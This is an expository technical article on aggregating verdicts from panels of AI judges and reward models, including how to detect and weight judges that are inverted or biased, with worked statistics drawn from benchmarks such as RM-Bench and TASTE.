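# Aggregating panels of AI judges when some judges are systematically wrong

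## What a panel of AI judges is and how a judge can point away from the truth

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that grades outputs. It receives an item (such as an answer to a question, or two answers to the same question) and instructions about what counts as good, and it returns a verdict. Developers use AI judges mostly because people are slow and expensive. For *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had experts label the feedback that five language models wrote on 366 faulty student programs, which took about 200 hours. A language model can label that much feedback far faster, and can do it again when the next model comes out.

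*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of judging. A judge may rate one output on its own, rate it by comparing it with a reference answer, or pick the better of two outputs.

A reward model does a similar job during training. Engineers usually start with a language model and train it on human choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people tend to choose. They then train a second model to produce outputs that score highly. A reward model can be treated as another judge when combining verdicts, but its errors are more serious than a benchmark judge's because they affect how the second model behaves, not just a benchmark score.

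### Why developers combine several judges

Any single judge has quirks. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts on LLMBar, a test set of answer pairs, and 32% of the verdicts of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Judges also tend to favour outputs from their own model family. The natural remedy is to ask several different models and hope that their quirks cancel out.

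The simplest way to combine the judges' verdicts is a majority vote. Judge i's vote, Vᵢ, is 1 if the judge passes an item and 0 if the judge rejects it. A panel of three passes the item if V₁ + V₂ + V₃ is at least 2. Every vote counts equally, and the method doesn't require knowing how good each judge is.

Panels of AI judges became common after Verga and colleagues, most of them at Cohere, proposed using one in 2024. Ruosen Li and two co-authors had already pooled AI judges in 2023, using large models to compare pairs of answers, but the usual judge was still a single large model, typically GPT-4. Verga's team replaced it with three smaller models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They took the majority verdict when judges marked answers right or wrong, and averaged the scores when judges rated answers from 1 to 5.

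Cohen's kappa measures agreement with human graders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On one set of factual questions, the panel reached 0.763 and GPT-4 reached 0.627, and the panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much. However, on another question set, Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel it belonged to, 0.873 to 0.867. GPT-4's lower score on the first set was also partly due to its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

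The method is still used, although the models in that study are long out of date. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, grade answers about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files by majority vote among GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and credit the Cohere proposal for the idea. Recent evidence also suggests that pooling helps. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the best way of forming three-judge groups cut average bias by 37.0% on sentiment ratings and 34.6% on toxicity ratings, relative to one judge. Using more than three judges added little.

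The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not, and err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure is 98%.

If a judge that is right only 30% of the time replaces one of the three, the majority is right when both good judges are right (64% of items) or when they split and the bad judge sides with the correct one (32% × 0.3, or 9.6%). The total is 73.6%, which is lower than the 80% accuracy of either good judge alone.

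### Counting a judge's errors

"Right 30% of the time" is too crude a description to act on, because it hides which mistakes the judge makes. Let Y be the true label of an item, 1 for good and 0 for bad. (For a pair of answers, Y = 1 can mean that the first answer is the better one.) Two rates then describe a judge:

- Sensitivity is the share of good items it passes, P(V = 1 | Y = 1).
- Specificity is the share of bad items it rejects, P(V = 0 | Y = 0).

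Both numbers come from the confusion matrix, a table showing how often the judge gives each verdict for each true label, as counts or rates. Youden's index, J, summarizes the matrix in one number, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. J equals the pass rate on good items minus the pass rate on bad items, which is probably easier to remember.

The table shows five imaginary judges, each grading 100 good and 100 bad answers. Each row lists the entries of one judge's confusion matrix and the rates calculated from them.

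| Judge | Good, passed | Good, rejected | Bad, passed | Bad, rejected | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 85 | 15 | 20 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One-sided | 97 | 3 | 77 | 23 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Inverted | 30 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Inverted on long answers only | 60 | 40 | 35 | 65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

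The random judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good. A judge can do this without guessing at random. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the extreme case of a judge that passes everything, which has sensitivity 1, specificity 0, and therefore J = 0.

The one-sided judge carries information, but nearly all of its errors fall on one class. For example, when Jain and colleagues had 14 language models check the feedback on student programs, most of the models passed more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A one-sided judge can also reject too many good answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had models check the reasoning behind answers to exam questions. On engineering questions,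 the judge Gemma 4 31B rejected 89% of one model's bad answers but passed only 47.5% of the good ones.

An inverted judge passes bad answers more often than good ones. A reader who knows about the inversion can still learn from its verdicts. The inversion could come from a programming error, such as code that reads "A" as "B", or from recording a "yes" to "does this answer contain an error?" as a pass. The judge might also respond to a feature, such as a confident tone, that goes with lower quality on the task at hand. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that a negative J means systematic misclassification and that flipping the output could correct it.

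They also show what J does to a comparison between models. If a share x of a model's outputs is good, the judge will pass a share

(1 − specificity) + J × x

of them. So J is the slope that connects real quality to measured quality. Suppose a model improves from 60% good outputs to 70%. The useful judge in the table would report a gain of 6.5 points and the one-sided judge a gain of 2. The inverted judge would report a loss of 3.

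The last judge in the table has a higher J than the one-sided judge, but its votes could still point away from the truth on some kinds of answers. Suppose half the answers of each class are short and half are long. On the short ones, the judge passes 45 of 50 good answers and rejects 45 of 50 bad ones, so J is 0.80. On the long ones, it passes 15 of 50 good answers and rejects 20 of 50 bad ones, so J is −0.30. The overall J is positive, so it doesn't reveal the inversion on long answers. Reversing all of this judge's votes would make it wrong on most short answers, while reversing none would leave it wrong on most long ones.

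A judge's J varies with the subject and with the model that wrote the answers. In Fiedler's experiment, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on biology answers written by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on biology answers by Gemma 3 12B. On maths the figures were 0.52 and 0.40. All sixteen estimates, across four subjects, two judges and two models, were above zero, though the interval around the lowest ran from −0.06 to 0.25. These results are good evidence that one number per judge isn't enough, but they don't yet provide evidence that a judge is inverted on any kind of item.

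Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to which kind of judge one has. Only about 7.5% of the human-labelled comments in the data of Jain and colleagues were invalid, so a judge that passed everything would have been about 92.5% accurate with a J of zero. Low accuracy can also make a judge look inverted when it is not. Fiedler estimates that on law questions Mistral Large passed 86% of Gemma 3's good answers and 72% of its bad ones. Although it passed good answers more often than bad ones, these rates imply an accuracy of about 47%, because the judge was lenient and only a third of the answers were good.

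### Two meanings of "correlated"

People call an inverted judge "anticorrelated" because its verdicts are negatively correlated with the truth. J measures this correlation for one judge at a time. They call a panel "correlated" when its judges' errors are correlated with each other, meaning that the judges tend to go wrong on the same items. Nine copies of one excellent judge would each have a high J, but the panel would be no more accurate than a single copy because they would all make the same errors.

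Plain agreement between judges settles neither matter. Two judges that each have sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 will agree on 82% of items even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, simply because both follow the truth. To see whether errors are related one has to hold the truth fixed and ask what is left over. Statisticians say that the verdicts are conditionally independent if, once one knows the true label, learning one judge's verdict tells one nothing more about another's. For a panel of m judges this means

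P(V₁, V₂, …, Vₘ | Y) = P(V₁ | Y) × P(V₂ | Y) × … × P(Vₘ | Y).

Given 1,000 good items, each of the two judges above wrongly rejects about 100. If their errors are conditionally independent, both reject the same item about 10 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). If the real count were 60, the judges would share errors, and the second rejection would be much weaker evidence than it would be under independence. Condorcet's argument requires both independence and competence. Real panels seem to be far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got roughly the same figure for 32.

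The two kinds of correlation can differ completely. Two judges could always agree on bad items and always disagree on good ones, with a coin flip deciding which verdict each gives. Each judge would then pass half the good items and half the bad ones, so each would have a J of zero. But comparing their verdicts would reveal the true label every time.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove a general version of this. They construct panels in which no judge is useful on its own. On these panels, a method that assumes conditional independence does no better than always guessing the more common label, however many judges there are, while the best possible method approaches zero error as the panel grows. The construction is extreme, and nobody should expect a real panel to look like it. But it shows that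 grading the judges separately and adding up the grades can miss information the panel provides.

### What to do with the bad judge

When a panel contains a judge whose verdicts are systematically wrong on some or all items, the person combining the verdicts has several options.

Whoever runs the panel can give every judge an equal vote. This needs no labelled data, and with pass-or-reject verdicts it limits the damage a bad judge can do, since that judge has only one vote. Numerical scores are more vulnerable. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that a single corrupted judge can bias standard polling without limit.

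A judge that is wrong more often than right can be given a negative weight, so that its rejection counts in favour of an item. Some standard formulas do this automatically, such as the log-odds weight log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when a judge's accuracy p is below one half. In a hypothetical panel of two 80% judges and one 30% judge, reversing the bad judge's vote raises the majority's accuracy from 73.6% to 86.4%. This calculation assumes that the 30% figure is known and will hold for the next batch of items, and that the judges err independently.

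A finer approach is to weight each verdict by the judge's full confusion matrix, so that a pass and a rejection from the same judge can carry different weights. For the one-sided judge in the table, 23 of its 26 rejections were of bad answers, but only 97 of its 174 passes were of good ones, so its rejections should count for much more than its passes. This approach requires estimating two rates per judge instead of one.

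Removing the inverted judge is simpler and relies less on the estimates. In the same hypothetical panel, removal gives 80% if a coin flip breaks ties. That is better than equal votes but worse than a reversal that works as planned, because removal discards any useful information in the inverted judge's votes.

Or they can try to repair the judge by rewriting its prompt or fixing the code that reads its verdicts. Jain and colleagues were at first missing about 9.7% of their verdicts because the output didn't fit the expected format. Cleaning up the data cut the panel's worst error under a simple majority vote from 14.8% to 4.8%. Prompt repairs are less predictable. In the Cohere experiments, the instruction not to overthink greatly improved GPT-4's judging but made GPT-3.5 a far worse judge.

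## Checking whether a judge is really worse than chance

Reversing a judge's votes helps only if the judge really is inverted. In the earlier example, the majority of three independent 80% judges is right 89.6% of the time. If someone mistakes a run of bad luck for inversion and reverses one of them, that judge becomes right only 20% of the time and the majority falls to 70.4%, below the 80% that any of the original judges would achieve alone. A score below 50% doesn't establish that J is negative, so the sign of J has to be determined before reversing any votes.

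### Where AI judges have scored below chance

The clearest case comes from *RM-Bench*, in which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models to find out how much the look of an answer affects its score. They collected 1,327 prompts, each with a right answer and a wrong one. For maths and coding prompts, they generated several answers with GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o plant an error in a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. For safety prompts, the right answer was a refusal if the request was harmful and a helpful reply if it only sounded alarming.

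Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the right answer has the richer style in another three, and the wrong answer does in the remaining three. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in each group.

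| Reward model | Right answer better styled | Same style | Wrong answer better styled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Average of the top twenty | 83.1% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 66.3% |

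The abstract of *RM-Bench* gives 46.6% as the average for leading models, but in the results it is the score of one model, Skywork, which had the best overall accuracy. The average for the top twenty models is close to that. Thirteen of the twenty scored below 50% when the wrong answer was better styled. On those pairs, Skywork scored 28.4% for maths and 30.7% for code. With 529 maths prompts and 228 coding prompts, both scores are too far below 50% to be bad luck.

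Liu and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's score predicts how well language models trained with it do at maths, code and safety tasks. Across four reward models, the correlation was 0.55. A correlation that strong would arise by luck about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The reward models are also two years old, so their scores shouldn't be taken to describe current ones.

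A more recent test gives low scores that are much harder to interpret. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of research judgment based on ten AI safety researchers' ratings of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers rated alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both ratings. Researchers who had taken no part in that discussion agreed about which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time.

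Nineteen AI models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5). Seven scored below 50%, which at face value would make them inverted judges.

### How many labels establish the sign

A judge that flips a coin on 92 pairs will get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8. About 95% of the time it will get between 37 and 55 right, which is roughly 40% to 60%. All seven low scores in *TASTE* are inside that range. Fable 5 is at the upper edge of the range, and Baig and colleagues describe it as narrowly above chance.

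The spread of scores looks like luck. Among nineteen independent coin-flippers, the worst would typically score about 40% and the best about 60%, almost exactly what the nineteen models did. The standard deviation of the models' scores is 5.1 points, and coin-flipping would give 5.2. A judge that is truly right 42% of the time would usually score within the same range, so these results don't prove that every model was guessing. But since luck could explain Gemini's 41%, that score isn't a good reason to reverse its votes.

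To find out how many labels would be enough, let p be the judge's true accuracy. The usual approximation is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]².

The 1.96 limits false alarms, so a coin-flipping judge will look different from chance only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power of the test at 80%, which is the probability of detecting a judge with accuracy p. The last column of the table applies a stricter limit, which keeps the probability of any false alarm among 40 judges to at most 5%.

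| True accuracy | J, with equal numbers of each true label | Labels needed for one judge | Labels needed when testing 40 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.10 | 780 | 1,650 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 195 | 410 |
| 35% | −0.30 | 85 | 180 |
| 30% | −0.40 | 47 | 100 |

Halving the distance between a judge's accuracy and 50% roughly quadruples the number of labels the test needs. With 92 labels, the test is reliable only for judges that are right about 36% of the time or less. Slightly inverted judges therefore take many more labels to find than badly inverted ones, but they also do less damage.

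These counts hold only if the labels are independent. The nine comparisons that *RM-Bench* makes for each prompt share the same content, so it is safer to count them as one label than as nine. The 92 pairs in *TASTE* reuse 50 proposals, some in as many as ten pairs, so they carry less information than 92 separate pairs would.

The counts also assume that the labels are correct. If 10% of them are wrong at random, a judge that is right 40% of the time will appear to be right 42% of the time, and showing that it is worse than chance will take about 300 labels instead of 195. When the labels are opinions, the agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of how many more labels are needed. If two labellers are equally accurate, err independently, and agree on a share A of the pairs, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(2A − 1).

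At 77% agreement, the factor is a little under 2. But before Baig and colleagues introduced the discussions and filtered for confidence, their researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which gives a factor of about 17. With those labels, it would take more than 3,000 pairs to show that a judge with 40% accuracy is inverted. Improving the labels probably helped more than collecting extra ones would have.

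Random mistakes in the labels pull every judge's score towards 50%. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they can make a good judge look worse than chance. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels in *TASTE*, so a model could lose a lot of points just by disagreeing with that person's taste.

### What happens when one tests dozens of judges

If we test 40 judges that guess at random against the 95% range, we should expect one to fall below it by luck. If the judges err independently, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 64%. The simplest protection is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests, as in the last column of the table. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

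It takes fewer labels to screen all the judges on a modest set, then test the few suspicious ones on a second set. The second set has to be new because the lowest-scoring of 40 judges has probably had some bad luck as well, so its first score exaggerates how inverted it is. On 92 pairs, the worst of 40 judges guessing at random would typically score about 39%, and on the next 92 it would score about 50%.

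### Ruling out faults in the set-up

A score below chance can come from the model, the prompt, the labels, or the code that connects them. It makes sense to check the code before blaming the model, because this check is quick and needs few labels.

Swapped answer labels are the first thing to look for. The benchmark might store the better answer as "B" while the scoring code expects "A", or one program might count from 0 and another from 1. Running the judge on twenty pairs that no working judge could get wrong, such as a correct sum against a blank page, will expose the swap. Random guessing would get all twenty wrong about once in a million tries, so a judge that gets them all wrong almost certainly has a fault in the code around it.

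A partial label swap is harder to notice than a complete one, which turns 80% accuracy into 20%. If someone merges two data sets of equal size that use opposite label conventions, a judge that is right 80% of the time on each will score 50% and seem no better than chance. Scoring each data set separately reveals the problem.

Errors in the code that reads the verdicts can also make a judge look worse than chance. Code that takes the last letter in "A is better than B" as the verdict will record the wrong answer whenever the judge phrases its verdict that way. Missing verdicts are usually less dangerous. If the code loses a share f of the verdicts at random and records them all as rejections, J shrinks to (1 − f) × J but keeps its sign. J can change sign only if the code loses verdicts on good items more often than on bad ones, which could happen if, for example, good answers are longer and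 leave too little space for the judge's reply. It is therefore useful to calculate the share of missing verdicts separately for each true label.

A judge's refusals also need checking. Fable 5 refused some of the questions in *TASTE*, and Baig and colleagues substituted its answer to the same pair in the other order. Failing that, they used its answer at a lower effort setting, and as a last resort the answer of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt were affected. If a judge refuses much more often than that, its score will partly reflect the substitute answers.

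Reward models can go wrong in the formula that produces the score. Some reward models are language models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from human choices without a separate reward model. Their score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability they give it, minus the logarithm of the probability a reference model gives it. The reference model is usually the version from before DPO training.

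Liu and colleagues tried leaving the reference model out. For a model trained on a preference data set called Nectar, accuracy was 44.6% without the reference and 58.8% with it. For one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers, the figures were 47.8% and 57.5%. Anyone who saw only the lower figures might have concluded that these models were inverted, when the score was just missing a term. (Without the reference, the score mostly measures how predictable the wording is.)

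For judges that compare pairs, the order of the answers can also make a judge look worse than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals in *TASTE* changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to score worst. If the better answer comes first in only 30% of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer will be right 30% of the time. It will look badly inverted, although it is only ignoring the content.

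The remedy is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the better answer both times on 25 of 100 pairs, the worse answer both times on 45, and whichever answer comes first on the other 30. Those 30 pairs give no evidence about inversion. A fair coin would split the remaining 70 at least as unevenly as 25 to 45 only about 2% of the time, so this judge probably does prefer worse answers.

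The last thing to vary is the prompt, which can matter more than all the rest. In *TASTE*, Claude Opus 5 judged the same pairs under four prompts. When asked to predict a researcher's preference, it scored 46% without any grading criteria, 51% with the researchers' criteria, and 35% with examples of past ratings instead. When given the criteria and asked for its own opinion, it scored 62%.

The 35% is the lowest of 76 scores, from nineteen models with four main prompts each. A coin-flipper would score that low on 92 pairs about once in 400 tries, but the chance that at least one of 76 scores would be that low is about one in six, if the scores are independent. The low score may also have a real cause, since Baig and colleagues found that models given examples often fell back on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Even if the inversion was real, it applied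 only to Opus 5 with that prompt, so reversing Opus 5's verdicts in general would have been a mistake.

### Measuring J instead of accuracy

Once the set-up is sound, the next step is to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately and compute J from them. A judge that always picks the first answer has a J of zero, as does a judge that passes everything, but the first judge's accuracy can be high or low depending on how often the better answer comes first.

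The standard error of J is

√(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of good items + specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of bad items),

and J plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. For the imaginary inverted judge from the introduction, whose J was −0.30 on 100 good and 100 bad answers, the interval runs from −0.43 to −0.17, so 200 labels are enough to establish that it is inverted.

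The formula also shows that a shortage of one kind of item can't be made up with more of the other kind. In the student feedback data from Jain and colleagues, 7.5% of comments are invalid, so a random sample of 780 would contain only about 58 invalid ones. For a judge that passes about half of each kind, the interval around J would be plus or minus 0.13. With 390 comments of each kind, it would be plus or minus 0.07. An analyst who can guess which items are probably bad, perhaps because a weaker model wrote them, should have people label extra items from that group.

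### How a judge can be right overall and inverted on one slice

The imaginary judge that was inverted only on long answers has real counterparts, and the *RM-Bench* results show how they come about. Liu and colleagues describe how a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three explanations of the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

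So being right was worth 0.01 (c, for content) and being longer was worth 0.19 (s, for style). The right answer leads by c + s when it is also better styled, by c when the styles match, and by c − s when the wrong answer is better styled. If s is larger than c, that last lead is negative, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher on those pairs even though it does respond to correctness.

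So a judge's overall accuracy also depends on how often the right answer is the better styled one. For pairs whose styles differ, Skywork's scores imply an accuracy of about 85% if the right answer is better styled in nine pairs out of ten. The same judge's implied accuracy falls to about 51% if the wrong answer is better styled in nine out of ten.

A judge's average accuracy on a group of pairs can hide subgroups where it is worse than chance. Skywork averaged 46.6% on pairs where the wrong answer is better styled, but the published averages show that its accuracy varied widely by subject. Its accuracy on safety prompts, over all styles, was 95.7%, so it can't have scored below about 87% on the safety pairs in this group. Since it scored 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code, and the four subjects count equally, it can't have scored above about 40% on factual chat. So the judge was very good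 on safety and worse than chance on the other three subjects. Reversing its votes on every pair with a better styled wrong answer would have made most of its safety verdicts wrong.

A current model may show a similar pattern. According to Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Since it was right on 60% of all 92 pairs, it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

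A plausible explanation is that the models focused too much on how well a proposal answered its question. The researchers had instructions not to do this, and the models saw the same instructions. Yet the question seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the others, and hiding it raised their accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points. Still, 18 pairs is very few. If nineteen judges guessed at random, the chance that at least one would get 4 or fewer right is about one in four. The evidence justifies collecting more same-question pairs, but not yet reversing any judgments.

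The direction of a bias also differs between models. Most reward models in *RM-Bench* did worse when the wrong answer was longer and better formatted, but SOLAR did better, scoring 69.4% compared with 57.5% when the right answer had the richer style. It apparently leaned towards short, plain answers. Subtracting points for length would therefore help BTRM Qwen2 but make SOLAR worse, so each judge needs its own test, even if a bias is well known in other models.

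Asking for a separate correctness score doesn't reliably solve this problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones on safety prompts, but on maths and code the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

An analyst should split the results by task, by style (above all, whether the worse answer is longer or more polished) and by difficulty. It is best to choose the slices before looking at the verdicts, because the number of tests grows quickly. Forty judges, four subjects and three style groups make 480 tests, and luck alone would make about 12 of them suggest inversion.

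Each slice also needs its own labels. Two hundred labels are enough to detect a judge that is right 40% of the time overall. Splitting them evenly over four slices leaves 50 per slice, which is only enough to detect a judge that is right about 30% of the time on that slice. When labels are scarce, most should go to the slice where there is a specific reason to expect the judge to be worse than chance. For a reward model, that is usually the pairs in which the wrong answer looks better.

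## Weighting judges when some answers are known

Labelled items can be used to estimate every judge's accuracy, as well as to expose an inverted judge. These estimates are enough to calculate how much each vote should count. If the judges err independently, the log-odds weights from the introduction are optimal.

### Deriving the log-odds weight

Suppose a judge has the same accuracy p on good and bad items, so its sensitivity and specificity both equal p. (A judge that errs mostly on one class needs a separate value for each.) This assumption is most plausible when the judge compares two answers shown in random order, because "good" then only means that the first answer is better.

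Let π be the share of good items. Before anyone votes, the odds that an item is good are π/(1 − π). The judge passes a good item with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p) and a rejection divides them by the same amount. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by four and a rejection divides them by four.

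If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, each verdict multiplies the odds in turn. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds that the item is good = log(π/(1 − π)) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where xᵢ is +1 if judge i passes the item and −1 if it rejects it, and

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

The panel passes the item if the total is above zero. No other rule based on the same votes is right more often, because this one picks the more probable label for every pattern of votes.

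Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They had in mind groups of people with a common goal, such as the three department heads who run a firm. Shapley and Grofman present the same theorem, which Shapley had proved independently, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). They add that it was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory, citing work from as early as 1961.

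One of their examples has five voters with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. The best voter alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time. The log-odds weights raise this to 92.7%. In effect, the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't. (The weights printed in the article are base-10 logarithms labelled as natural ones. This makes no difference, since changing the base multiplies every weight by the same number.)

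A judge's weight depends only on its own accuracy. Whoever runs the panel can therefore add or remove a judge without recalculating the other weights, as long as the errors are independent.

The first term, log(π/(1 − π)), acts like an extra vote that is the same on every item. It is zero when half the items are good. In the student feedback data from Jain and colleagues, where about 92.5% of the comments were valid, it would be about 2.5. That is almost twice the weight of a judge who is right 80% of the time, so the panel would need strong evidence to reject a comment.

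### Why 30% accuracy is as useful as 70%

A judge with 70% accuracy has a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and a judge with 30% accuracy has a weight of −0.85. The two are equally informative because if we know that a judge is wrong 70% of the time, we can reverse its verdicts and be right 70% of the time. A judge with 50% accuracy has a weight of zero. It is equally likely to pass good and bad items, so its verdicts don't change the odds that an item is good.

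Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, worked out how quickly the weighted rule improves as judges join. They assume independent judges and equal numbers of good and bad items. The panel's error then depends on a sum they call the committee potential, to which each judge contributes

(p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)).

The probability of a wrong decision is provably at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is a sum over all judges. This probability also has a proven lower bound, so it can be small only if Φ is large.

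Both factors change sign at 50% accuracy, so their product is never negative. A judge with 10% accuracy contributes 0.88, the same as one with 90%, while a judge with 40% or 60% accuracy contributes only 0.04. By this measure, one severely inverted judge is as useful as about twenty slightly competent ones. This is correct provided that the inversion is known and stable.

### An example with three judges

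Three hypothetical judges with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 25% would have weights of 1.39, 0.85 and −1.10 if they graded equal numbers of good and bad items and made errors independently.

A simple majority is right when at least two of the three judges are right. All three are right on 14% of items, only the first two on 42%, only the first and third on 6%, and only the second and third on 3.5%. The majority is therefore right on 65.5% of items, which is worse than either of the first two judges alone.

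Dropping the third judge gives 80.0% accuracy if the first judge decides whenever the remaining two disagree, as the weights imply. Deciding those cases by coin flip would give 75%. Reversing the third judge's answers makes it 75% accurate, and the majority is then right 84.5% of the time. The weighted rule always agrees with this majority, because any two of the three weights add up to more than the remaining one when all are taken in absolute value.

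The table shows the four patterns in which a simple majority passes the item.

| Judge 1 (80%) | Judge 2 (70%) | Judge 3 (25%) | Weighted total | Probability that the item is good | Weighted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.13 | 76% | Pass |
| Pass | Pass | Reject | 3.33 | 97% | Pass |
| Pass | Reject | Pass | −0.56 | 36% | Reject |
| Reject | Pass | Pass | −1.64 | 16% | Reject |

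In the third row, the best judge and the third judge pass the item, but the weighted rule rejects it. The third judge is inverted, so its pass is evidence against the item, and together with the second judge's rejection it outweighs the best judge's approval. For the same reason, the unanimous pass in the first two rows is weaker evidence for the item than the two-to-one pass in which the inverted judge dissents.

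The weighted rule and the majority disagree on 38% of items, counting both the vote patterns in which the majority accepts and their mirror images, in which it rejects. When the two disagree, the weighted rule is right three quarters of the time.

A judge can have a negative weight and still never change a decision. If the third judge were right 40% of the time instead of 25%, its weight would be −0.41. The second and third judges together could no longer outweigh the first, so the weighted rule would follow the first judge and be right 80.0% of the time, the same as if the third judge weren't there. Reversing the third judge's answers and taking a simple majority would be slightly worse, at 78.8%. On this panel, reversing the third judge beats dropping it only if its accuracy is below about 37%. Showing that a 40% judge is inverted would take about 195 labels, and doing so here would not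 improve the panel's accuracy.

### Estimating the weights from few labels

In practice, nobody knows a judge's accuracy p exactly. The obvious way to estimate it is to test the judge on m labelled items. If the judge gets k right, the estimate is k/m and the judge's weight is log(k/(m − k)).

This estimate is unreliable when m is small. A judge that gets all of five items right receives an infinite weight and overrules the rest of the panel on every item. A judge that gets none of three right receives a weight of minus infinity, although a coin-flipping judge would do that badly one time in eight.

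The usual remedy is to begin with a belief about the judge's accuracy and let the labels revise it. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to write down such a belief. It has two parameters, α and β, and here they work like earlier test results: α verdicts that were right and β that were wrong. Berend and Kontorovich show that the best weight is then

w = log((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

With α = β = 1, every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The table compares that prior with one that has a mean accuracy of about 70% (α = 7, β = 3). The test results are invented.

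| Right answers on the test | No prior | α = β = 1 | α = 7, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | −∞ | −1.39 | 0.15 |
| 1 of 4 | −1.10 | −0.69 | 0.29 |
| 5 of 20 | −1.10 | −0.98 | −0.41 |
| 25 of 100 | −1.10 | −1.07 | −0.89 |

The last three judges all scored 25%, but the prior pulls a judge's weight closer to zero when the judge has been tested on fewer labels, an effect called shrinkage. With α = β = 1, shrinkage never changes the weight's sign, so any judge that scores below half gets a negative weight, however few labels there are. A judge that is truly right 60% of the time would score below half on 20 labels about 13% of the time, and the formula would then count its votes in reverse. The damage would usually be small because the weight would be close to zero. For example, a judge that gets 9 of 20 right has a weight of −0.18.

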